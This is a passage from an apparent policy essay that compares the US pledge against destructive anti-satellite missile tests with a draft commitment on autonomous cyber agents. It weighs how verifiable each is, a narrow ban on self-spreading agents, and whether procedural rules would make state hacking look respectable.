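In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles that fly directly up from Earth to hit a satellite. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) called it the first such declaration and cited Russia's destruction of a satellite five months earlier. The promise came with no treaty or inspectors. Even so, 37 other states had joined by January 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9. SpaceNews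 (2023) lists China and Russia among the opponents and India among nine states that abstained.

No state could hide a breach of this pledge. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* reports that on the day of the Russian test, US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris. States also give up little by keeping the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that such tests have little military use, and the Pentagon supported the pledge because debris threatens American satellites too.

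Cyber operations differ from anti-satellite missile tests on almost every point. The Secure World Foundation says that others can trace these missiles immediately but can't do the same with cyberattacks. The US government took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite in a test like this, while far more have hackers. The pledge also leaves states free to develop the missiles and even to use them in a war, whereas the draft would restrict real operations. And the United States had not carried out such a test since 2008 when it gave them up, but it is still building its cyber agents.

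The pledge has not been especially secure either. Congress never made it law, so any administration can drop it. In July 2026 the American delegation gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the Lowy Institute found that none mentioned the pledge. In 1985 Congress had barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. A conditional promise like this is easier to accept because it ends when the other side cheats, but it suits only conduct that the other side can see.

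The closest match in the draft is the ban on unsupervised spreading. A self-copying agent spreads to third parties' networks, where they can study it and publish their findings. It harms bystanders and sometimes the country that released it, and a state that wants to attack one network usually gains little by infecting thousands of others. A first pledge might therefore contain only this ban and the deny list. Each state could then write the approval, stop and logging rules into its own law. American officials told the same UN working group that bans on technologies are unworkable and that they prefer voluntary rules, so a narrow pledge about conduct may suit them better than a ban on agents.

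### Whether rules would make autonomous hacking respectable

Rules for how to do something tend to imply that doing it is acceptable. A government caught in a foreign ministry's network could answer that a named official had approved the operation, the server was on the approved list and the logs were in order. This would make the intrusion sound responsible without helping the ministry. Advocates of restraint make a related argument, reported in Lawfare, that American hacking legitimises hacking against America.

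The August memorandum supports this objection better than any hypothetical case. It has named approvers, written approval and a duty to stop, and its purpose is to let private companies do more hacking. CSIS describes it as part of a more aggressive American posture in cyberspace. The careful procedure probably made the expansion of private hacking easier to defend.

The usual reply is that the law of war limits how armies fight without approving of war. A commitment could likewise state that it gives no one a right to enter another country's systems. The absence of rules has not prevented automated operations either, since the Chinese group automated most of its campaign without any rules that made this seem legitimate.

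That reply seems right about bans on particular effects, because a promise never to attack hospitals does not endorse attacks on anything else. It is less convincing about procedure, because a government that published its approval process but refused to rule out attacks on hospitals would improve its reputation without giving other states anything to check.
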